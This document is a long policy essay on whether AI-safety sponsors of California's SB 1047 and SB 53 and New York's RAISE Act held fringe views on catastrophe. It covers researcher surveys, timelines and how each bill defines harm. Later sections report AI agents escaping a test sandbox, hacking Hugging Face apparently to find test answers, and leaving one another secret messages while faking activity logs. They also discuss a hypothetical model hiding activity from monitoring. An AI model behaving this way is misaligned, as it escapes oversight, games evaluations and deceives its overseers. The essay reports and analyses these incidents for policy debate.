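
The Center for AI Safety openly believes that extinction from AI is possible, and its 2023 statement called for reducing that risk to be a "global priority". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, described how it might happen in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between companies and between armies would favor AI systems that pursue their own interests, and that people would gradually lose control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, covers a broader list of dangers: malicious use, races between developers, careless organizations and rogue AI. Woodside later co-founded Secure AI Project.

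Hendrycks did not put these ideas aside during the campaign. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's list of media appearances includes an item from 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, about whether humanity is "sleepwalking" into an AI takeover. But when arguing for the bill itself, Goldman reports, Hendrycks told Bloomberg it was about national security, particularly protecting critical infrastructure. A suspicious reader could take this as a respectable cover for the real motive, but it could equally be a fair description of a bill narrower than its sponsor's worries.

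All three sponsors made statements on the day of the veto, and Scott Wiener's office published them together. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said that, according to experts, catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said that AI systems "may soon be used to cause catastrophic harm to society", and gave the examples of biological weapons, a shutdown of the power grid and disruption of the financial system. Both groups said that a catastrophe might come soon, but neither gave a date, said that one was probable or mentioned extinction.

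Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action talked about the power of the technology industry and didn't mention catastrophe. The sponsors' joint letter for SB 53 the following year didn't depend on any timetable either.

The claim that the sponsors believed in near-term catastrophe is therefore true of some of them, if believing that catastrophe may happen soon is enough. It poorly describes Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both California bills.

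### How many AI researchers agree

Both sides cited *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) more than any other survey. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted, in the autumn of 2023, a few months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. To test how much the wording mattered, it gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

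| What the researchers had to give a probability for | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. So at the time of SB 1047, many AI researchers took extinction seriously, but few thought it likely.

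The exact percentages deserve little trust. The second row covers only extinction caused by losing control of AI, so its numbers should be lower than those in the first row, but they are higher. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such problems and mention a related experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question included the odds of some rare events for comparison. The survey probably shows, at most, that many researchers did not think the risk was negligible.

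Researchers were more united about misuse. About 73% thought AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Wiener's office quoted that figure after the veto. It is good evidence that worrying about AI and mass-casualty weapons was normal in the field, but it doesn't show that researchers expected such an attack soon. The question covered the next thirty years, and a researcher could choose "extreme" for a scenario that was unlikely but terrible.

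Other answers fit the opponents' view better. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers evidently saw some chance of AI ending in disaster but still didn't want it slowed down.

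Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because many questions came from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other skeptics also declined, the results overstate the field's concern. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responded to criticisms of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust it was.

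*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024, while the California Assembly was considering SB 1047. It asked them to name the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control problems. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In the full sample of 4,260, 87% thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

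This result is compatible with the earlier survey, although O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a correction to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and mass unemployment a 60% chance may well name unemployment. The later survey shows that few researchers prioritized existential risk the way the Center for AI Safety does, not that few thought it possible. Its response rate was only 7.6%, and its leading category, malicious use, covers ordinary crime as well as mass-casualty attacks.

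Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to worry more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with the subject's basic concepts were the least concerned, and Grace and colleagues noticed something similar among people who had thought more about AI risks. The arguments may persuade people who study them, worried people may be more likely to study them, or the pattern may come from Ball's "echo chamber", and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

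Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% had preferred slower progress, but the questions differed, so the real change could be smaller.

### Who holds the view

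A minority view can still be respectable if leading figures in the field hold it, and many such figures signed the 2023 extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Wiener's office called the two most cited AI researchers of all time, supported SB 1047. Ball argued that "a handful of academics" were lending credibility to the others who held this view. Famous researchers also opposed the bill, including LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng.

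VentureBeat reported in September 2024 that more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They cited the risks of easier access to biological weapons and of attacks on critical infrastructure. LeCun responded that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he attributed to inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". Inexperience could plausibly explain some of the signatures, but not Hinton's endorsement of the letter.

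The heads of the companies have also given high numbers. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all given probabilities of around 10–25% in interviews, while LeCun's is below 0.01%. Forecasters tend to fall in between. The same paper reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus put AI's contribution to the risk of near or total extinction by 2100 at about three percentage points. Critics have long suspected that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, and the paper notes that all three continued to build AI.

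That suspicion became harder to maintain in September 2026, when the warnings came from AI company employees. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on resigning that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post). An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thought the chance of extinction was at least 10% and called this "ridiculously high".

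Paul Christiano, who had endorsed Wiener's outline bill in 2023, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano and Nanda work on safety, a job that people who fear AI are more likely to choose. That explains Coxon's view less well, because Coxon worked on making models more capable.

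These people are still not the whole profession. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". The article cites no survey for this, but it is probably right about near-term extinction, which is all the statement covers. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance over the long run would not have disagreed. By September, several executives had endorsed slowing AI down, and the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that the argument over such scenarios was heating up. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) says the question has moved "from the margins to mainstream" debate. The paper also put the 2023 survey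 question to 241 AI models, but their answers add little about what experts think, since the models learned from what people had written.

Governments and developers have taken the possibility seriously without committing themselves to a probability. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired. The report treats loss of control as a real possibility, though experts disagree about it and the systems of early 2026 could not yet cause it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes Wiener replying to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator that AI companies had already accepted safety measures in their promises to the White House. That is a fair answer to the claim that the concerns are "non-existent", although a company may agree to safety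 measures for the sake of good relations.

### Forecasts of timing

The sponsors' view was most open to challenge on timing, because many people who accept that AI could be catastrophic expect that to take decades. Forecasts of when AI will become very capable are only an indirect guide to when it could cause a catastrophe. Extinction through loss of control probably requires AI that is better than people at most things, but an AI would only need to be good at one thing to help someone make a virus.

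In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. On those figures, anyone who thinks a superhuman AI may escape control in the next few years has a much earlier date in mind than the typical expert. But experts whose median date is decades away may still see some chance of a much earlier one. In the 2023 survey, researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027.

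These forecasts are also quite sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead of every *task*, which should be nearly the same question, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Readers also sometimes disagree about what a forecast means. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented earlier results from an expert panel, reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and a commenter argued that this misreported the experts' answers.

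Researchers in 2023 were too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Success in mathematics doesn't imply that AI can take over the world or design a pathogen, but it makes "most experts think this is decades away" a weaker argument than it was in 2024.

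*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would have catastrophic results within five years. For a scenario in which organizations and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate exceeded 10% for 18 of the 24. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, attacking computer systems or copying itself.

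The sponsors' warnings look mild next to these numbers, but there are good reasons not to take the numbers at face value. The study counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panelists may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance, which suggests that many members had something less than mass death in mind. People who join a long study of AI risk are also likely to be more worried than average. Still, the study shows that by late 2025, belief in possible catastrophe within five years was common among people who work on AI risk, well beyond the four sponsors.

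### What has happened since the veto

Developers themselves began taking precautions in case their models could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to people with only a basic technical background. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

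Cyberattacks provide firmer evidence because they have already happened. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organizations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people made a few of the decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. In December 2024, Casado had argued that models far more powerful than GPT-2, which many people had once thought too dangerous to release, had had "minimal effects on the threat landscape", but a year later that was out of date, at least for cyberattacks.

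In 2026, AI agents did some of this without anyone asking them to. Reuters reported that by December OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

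None of this was a catastrophe on the scale that the bills define. Opponents can fairly say that no such disaster has come in the more than two years since the Action Fund warned of threats that might arrive quickly. This is only very slight evidence for the skeptics, though, and would hardly move anyone who started with a firm opinion. Even if the chance of a disaster were as high as 5% a year, two years would pass without one about 90% of the time, which is not much less often than if the risk were practically zero.

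The incidents are more informative, because the two sides expected different things to happen short of a catastrophe. In 2024 Midha described AI models as "neutral pieces of technology" comparable to databases, and thought the danger lay in malicious users. But databases do not leave their test environment and break into another company, as an AI agent did. Gandhi's warning that AI might soon be useful for attacks, and Calvin's that threats could develop quickly, look more credible now than they did then. The evidence for extinction is much weaker. An agent hacking a website because it was poorly contained does not show that it could resist people determined to shut it off. The biological safeguards are weaker evidence still, since they reflect what companies couldn't rule out, and nobody knows whether an unprotected model would have led to an attack.

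### The skeptical case in 2026

Casado's general argument has held up better than the examples. It concerns the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning how much danger the technology adds beyond that of the computers, search engines and textbooks people had before. Governments already have laws and agencies to deal with hackers and terrorists. Casado would add special rules for AI only after research had shown what new danger it brings, because rules aimed at imagined dangers waste effort and may weaken security. In late 2024, Casado could say with some justification that the research consisted mostly of open questions and hypotheticals. But if the new danger is a mass-casualty attack, there may be no clear evidence until the attack happens.

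Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a more careful argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer, at which AI has become extremely good, and open-ended tasks, at which it has improved less. They also argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

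If they are right, the Riemann hypothesis is a misleading guide to the near future, because few tasks are as easy to check as a proof. Predictions of sudden catastrophe from superhuman AI would also be wrong, or at least very premature. But their argument applies less to misuse and hacking, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for a large organization to reform itself. They call society's ability to withstand such shocks the most neglected defense against AI risks, which implies that they think those risks are real.

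This position is much closer to the sponsors' than LeCun's was to Hendrycks's in 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to reform institutions and prepare for harm. Disclosure and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53, would help them do that whichever side is right about superintelligence.

### Whether a rare view is a reason against a law

If the opponents were right that hardly any informed people expected a catastrophe soon, that would be a reason to doubt the sponsors' view, particularly if those people had studied the arguments and rejected them. Field's findings suggest that many AI experts had never studied the arguments in much detail.

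It would be a weaker reason to reject the bills. A legislator doesn't have to think a disaster is likely to guard against it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. For example, a law that lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand would prevent an average of $100 million in damage a year, and would be worth having if it cost less than that. The probability still matters, because someone who puts the whole yearly risk at one in ten thousand would say the law could save at most $10 million a year, and might reasonably vote against it.

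A well-known weakness of this reasoning is that a large enough imagined disaster can seem to justify any law. Lawmakers therefore need some evidence that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it, and they should ask for more evidence when the law is more burdensome. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made this sort of objection when she said that SB 1047 had "little evidentiary basis", as From the New World quoted her. Her objection had more force against that bill, with its shutdown and testing duties, than it would have against SB 53, which mainly makes companies disclose evidence.

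People's positions on SB 1047 did not always follow from their beliefs about catastrophe. Amodei, whose estimates of the risk were among the higher ones, said in June 2024 that it was too early for this kind of regulation and that the industry should first agree on what good safety policies look like, according to Goldman. Olle backed the bill for reasons unrelated to whether or when AI might kill many people.

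## Whether the bills wrote that view into law

The opponents' argument also requires the bills to depend on the sponsors' view of catastrophe, because a group with unusual beliefs can still draft an ordinary law. The definitions of harm are the best place to check this, since most of the duties in these bills concern only the harms defined there.

### How the bills define harm

Each definition lists kinds of event and sets a minimum size. None refers to human extinction, how likely a disaster is, or when one might happen. In the table below, SB 1047's final text comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The other texts come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), both in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The amendment published by the New York State Senate has the same definition as SB 53, so those two laws share a column.

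| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | $500 million, except for weapons, where only casualties count | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
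| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creating or using one | Creating or using one | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | No separate clause, but could count as an autonomous crime | Any cyberattack, if no human meaningfully oversees it |
| Autonomous crime | Serious crimes committed with limited human oversight | Serious crimes committed with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight |
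| Loss of control | No separate clause | No separate clause | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of similar severity | None | None |

These minimums are high for a safety law but very low for a law about human extinction. An event that kills 51 people is closer in scale to a bad industrial accident or a terrorist attack. SB 1047 did not set a number for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide.

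Both California bills also exclude some harms that AI did little to cause. Under SB 53, a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model. Both bills met Casado's demand to consider only the danger that AI adds, at least for risks from information.

SB 53, the compromise that Newsom signed and Meta praised, has a clause about loss of control in its definition of harm. SB 1047 has no such clause, although it was the bill that opponents attacked most fiercely as a product of "doomers". Similarly, SB 1047's opening statement of purpose lists weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, while SB 53's lists hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control". New York's RAISE Act uses the sentence from SB 53 without the part that names particular dangers.

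SB 53 is also narrower than SB 1047 on cyberattacks by human hackers. SB 1047 would have covered a criminal gang's attack on a power grid if the gang had used a model's precise instructions. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully oversees it, so it would exclude an attack the gang directed itself. A legislator who worried about criminals but not about rogue AI would have had good reason to prefer SB 1047's wording.

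### Which clauses depend on loss of control

Someone sure that AI will never escape human control could still support much of these bills. The threat from terrorists and hackers is enough to justify the clauses on weapons, the protection of models against theft, and SB 1047's rule that cloud companies must identify their largest customers. Whistleblower protection doesn't depend on any theory of AI. SB 1047 would have let employees report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if their employer had broken no law.

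Other clauses make little sense unless an AI system might act against its developer's wishes:

- SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list evading control as one way for a model to cause a catastrophe.
- Both laws require developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody is hurt.
- Both require large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company.
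- The RAISE Act as passed required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could evade control.
- SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed could both treat a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident.

SB 1047's shutdown duty is harder to classify. It would help against misuse, since a company that discovered customers using its model to attack hospitals would want to switch the model off. But the bill required developers to have this ability before training began, and to be able to stop training as well. A model in training has no customers to misuse it. Apart from theft, the main reason to stop training in an emergency is that the model itself is doing something dangerous.

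The clauses on autonomous crime are also a mixed case. They would cover an AI with aims of its own, but such crime doesn't require one. An AI agent told to make money might commit fraud because its developer tested it badly, which is an ordinary product failure on a large scale. A criminal could also release an agent and leave it to work alone.

Even if skeptics are right about loss of control, most of the clauses on it burden developers very little. If models never deceive their developers, companies will have no deception to report and will only have wasted some time on a few pages of their frameworks. SB 1047's shutdown duty was more demanding because developers would have had to build the capability even if they never used it. All of the bills reflect the sponsors' concern, but the laws that passed address it mostly through monitoring and reporting.

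### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

Two imaginary cases show how much the difference matters. In the first, a customer makes and releases a pathogen with help from a publicly available model, killing 60 people. The model gave expert advice that the customer could not have found elsewhere.

SB 1047 would have required the most before the attack. The developer would have had to assess whether its model could help cause such a disaster and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released the model if the risk was still unreasonable. After the attack, it would have had 72 hours to report it, assuming that 60 deaths count as mass casualties. If the developer had caused the deaths by breaking one of its duties, the Attorney General could have sought damages as well as fines.

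The RAISE Act as passed had similar duties, but 60 deaths are too few for its definition of critical harm. The developer would probably still have had to report the attack, because the bill also covered unauthorized uses of a model that gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. If the attack had killed 100 people, the developer could have argued that the customer alone was responsible. Under the bill, a harm inflicted by someone else counted against a developer only if all of the following were true:

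- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's act was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.
- A better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

An attack that kills 60 people meets SB 53's threshold, but the developer's duties before the attack are mainly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles this kind of risk, follow it, and summarize its risk assessment when it releases the model. After the attack, it has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident still puts lives in immediate danger. A developer that followed a lenient framework and told the truth about it would not have violated SB 53, however poor its safeguards were, though victims might still sue it for negligence. The amended RAISE Act leads to nearly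 the same result, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

If the police had arrested the customer before the release, neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act would have required a report, because nobody would have been harmed. The two earlier bills could have required one if the company's safeguards had failed badly enough to show a greater risk of mass casualties. None of these results depends on whether AI might escape human control.

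### A model that deceives its developer

In the second case, a company uses an unreleased model to write software. The model hides some of its activity from the company's monitoring system, and nobody is hurt.

Most of SB 1047's safety duties would have applied here too. The developer would have had to assess the model and add safeguards before using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, even if no outsider had access to it. The developer would have had to report the deception within 72 hours if it "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm. It would also have needed the ability to shut the model down and a written account of when it would do so.

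The RAISE Act as passed would have worked in much the same way, without the shutdown duty. It defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model. But it made an exception for developing the model, so a company might have argued that writing software for that purpose didn't count as deployment.

SB 53 covers internal use differently. The company must address it in its framework and send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. It must also file a report within 15 days if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around the company's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The bill also lets employees who work on these risks take their concerns to the Attorney General.

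The amended RAISE Act has the same conditions and a 72-hour deadline but no whistleblower section. It is slightly stricter about the summaries, because New York's new office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, while in California the developer can set a different schedule itself.

The Hugging Face hack came close to this case, although it also harmed another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed system whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported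 that the agents had left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

The state decided that SB 53 did not require a report, for reasons that aren't obvious. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is doubtful because the exception is for evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation was about hacking, and faking activity logs looks a lot like deceiving whoever monitors them.

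The state's conclusion is easier to defend on the law's last condition, because breaking into one company does not obviously demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But models that can get out of a closed system and hide the evidence seem to be what the clause was meant to cover. The officials Mission Local quoted didn't say which condition the incident had failed to meet.

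Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right, since the bill's definition of an incident included a model's unrequested behavior and made no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The episode weakens the charge that SB 53 put the sponsors' fears into law. The law has a clause about models deceiving their developers, yet California decided that the best-known example of AI agents escaping did not fall under it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. But OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security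 and expose confidential information, so a model that deceived only its own developer would not have qualified.

### Wiener's letter and Calvin's list

Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 addressed "hypothetical existential risks". Wiener replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that whatever people thought of "Terminator"-style risks, they "are not the focus of this legislation". He said the bill was about severe and tangible dangers, such as models that help create new pathogens or carry out cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He called these harms "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)" and said they were the same types of risk as in President Biden's executive order on AI.

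Eight days later Calvin gave 80,000 Hours a longer list of the risks that both the bill and Biden's order covered. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the list included AI systems "autonomously causing different types of havoc and evading human control in different ways".

The bill's text supports Wiener's account of its focus, since weapons and attacks on infrastructure come first and the definition never mentions extinction. But the examples in his letter left out the third kind of risk, AI escaping control, which the bill covered through its clauses on autonomous crime, unrequested behavior and shutdown. A reader of the letter could easily have wrongly concluded that SB 1047 didn't address it. After the Hugging Face hack, Calvin told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take more measures against "these sort of loss-of-control incidents".

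Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, supports Calvin's account. Its definition of the most dangerous models gave three examples of what they might do: make it much easier for people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. So the federal government had officially recognized the most contested of the bill's three risks before Wiener introduced the bill. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53's clause on deception still closely resembles the order's third example.

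The order is weaker evidence of an independent judgment. If AI-safety groups influenced its computing thresholds, as Ball argued, they may well have influenced its list of dangers too. It also required much less than SB 1047. Developers of the largest models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety tests, but they didn't have to hire auditors or build a way to shut a model down.

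### What companies had already promised

Calvin also defended the bill by saying it turned the companies' voluntary promises into law. Wiener wrote much the same to Lofgren: the bill's "heart" was to make the largest developers do the safety evaluations they had "repeatedly committed to perform".

Promises that AI companies made to the White House cover much of the bill. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to test new models for biological and cyber dangers, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do. They also agreed to consider whether a model could copy itself, which is a concern about loss of control.

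At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and state what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. That promise goes further than SB 53, which bans no releases, and resembles the bans in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed. The main difference is that each company could choose its own limit, while under either bill a court would have decided what counted as an "unreasonable risk".

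SB 1047 also included requirements the companies had not agreed to in these promises, such as annual compliance audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to a state, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a shutdown capability in place before training. Its rules for cloud companies went beyond the promises too. Calvin was therefore right about the bill's core, but he made the bill as a whole sound closer to the promises than it was.

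His description fits SB 53 better. According to that law's findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks as "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. SB 53 mostly requires a company to do what it has said it will do, which is close to what Calvin had claimed for SB 1047.

### What the bills left out

The bills also omit much of what some people worried about AI catastrophe wanted. Calvin gave 80,000 Hours the examples of licensing, strict liability and government testing of models. None of these is in SB 1047, SB 53 or either version of the RAISE Act.

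**Licensing** would require a developer to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model. Wiener pointed out to Lofgren that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended a similar rule to Congress. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to send the Attorney General a redacted copy of its safety protocol, but would not have had to wait for approval. The amended RAISE Act comes closest to licensing by requiring large developers to register, but nothing in its registration section lets the state refuse a registration because a model is unsafe.

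Strict liability would have made a developer pay for any damage its model caused, however careful the developer had been. SB 1047 instead required reasonable care. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* uses the heading "Strict Liability" for the original RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models. That label is misleading because the ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable. Both versions of the RAISE Act also state that they create no right for private citizens to sue.

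**Government testing** would have had the state's own experts test models. SB 1047 left testing to developers and checking to auditors they hired, though the Attorney General could ask for the full reports. A new nine-member state board would have approved changes to the computing thresholds. The bill reserved one seat for an expert in AI safety, one for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, so the sponsors' allies would not have controlled the board.

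None of the bills would have capped the size of models or paused their development either. These omissions are good evidence that the bills were more moderate than the views of the movement's most worried members. They don't show what the sponsors ultimately wanted, since advocates ask for what might pass. Calvin said many opponents saw SB 1047 as the first step toward shutting down AI development. That may be a reason to oppose a later bill, but SB 1047 itself would not have shut down development.

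### Regulating models that did not yet exist

The best remaining objection concerns the bills' overall design. When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover, according to the host of 80,000 Hours. The computing and cost thresholds were meant to cover future models. But if AI was going to improve slowly, the state could have waited to see what went wrong and then written better rules. Acting so early makes sense only to someone who thinks that danger may arrive quickly. Eight members of Congress from California had made a similar point in a letter to Newsom, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

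The bills also regulate models rather than their uses, an approach Newsom criticized in his veto message on SB 1047. A law about uses would set rules for a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients, or a power company that uses it to run equipment, whichever model they chose. These bills instead put duties on the developer, and SB 1047's duties began before the model existed. That approach assumes a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its developer intends it for.

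Opponents were right that the bills depend on an assumption about how soon AI could become dangerous, but the assumption is weaker than they claimed. Wiener published his first outline in September 2023, and the first duties under SB 53 began more than two years later, in January 2026. A legislator who thought there was a modest chance of serious danger within a few years therefore had a reason to start early.

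The sponsors weren't the only ones who made this assumption. The companies' promises to the White House about new models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. By making these promises, the companies accepted that it was sensible to prepare for dangers that the models of the time did not pose.

Starting early could still have made companies pay for precautions they didn't need. A threshold does little harm if nobody reaches it, but companies might well have reached it with models that turned out to be safe. The computing power used to train a model is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. According to SB 53's findings, smaller models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave people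 unprotected. SB 53 handles this better than SB 1047 did because it mostly gathers evidence.

They also report that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented. The 2026 break-ins support the expectation of rapid progress in hacking but are much weaker evidence about pathogens.

Whether it is better to regulate models or uses depends on the harm. Rules about uses fit many familiar problems, such as an unfair algorithm that decides who gets a public benefit. Critics complained that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, disinformation and environmental damage (CalMatters, 2025). But a rule for users would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was testing the models and no customer was using them.

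Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the hack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought that regulation should come from the federal government. He blamed the incident on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding them for success, and wanted a new federal institute to regulate it. His proposal would regulate how companies build their models, and in that respect it is closer to SB 1047 than to a law about how models are used.

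## Funding, conflicts of interest and the companies' counter-campaign

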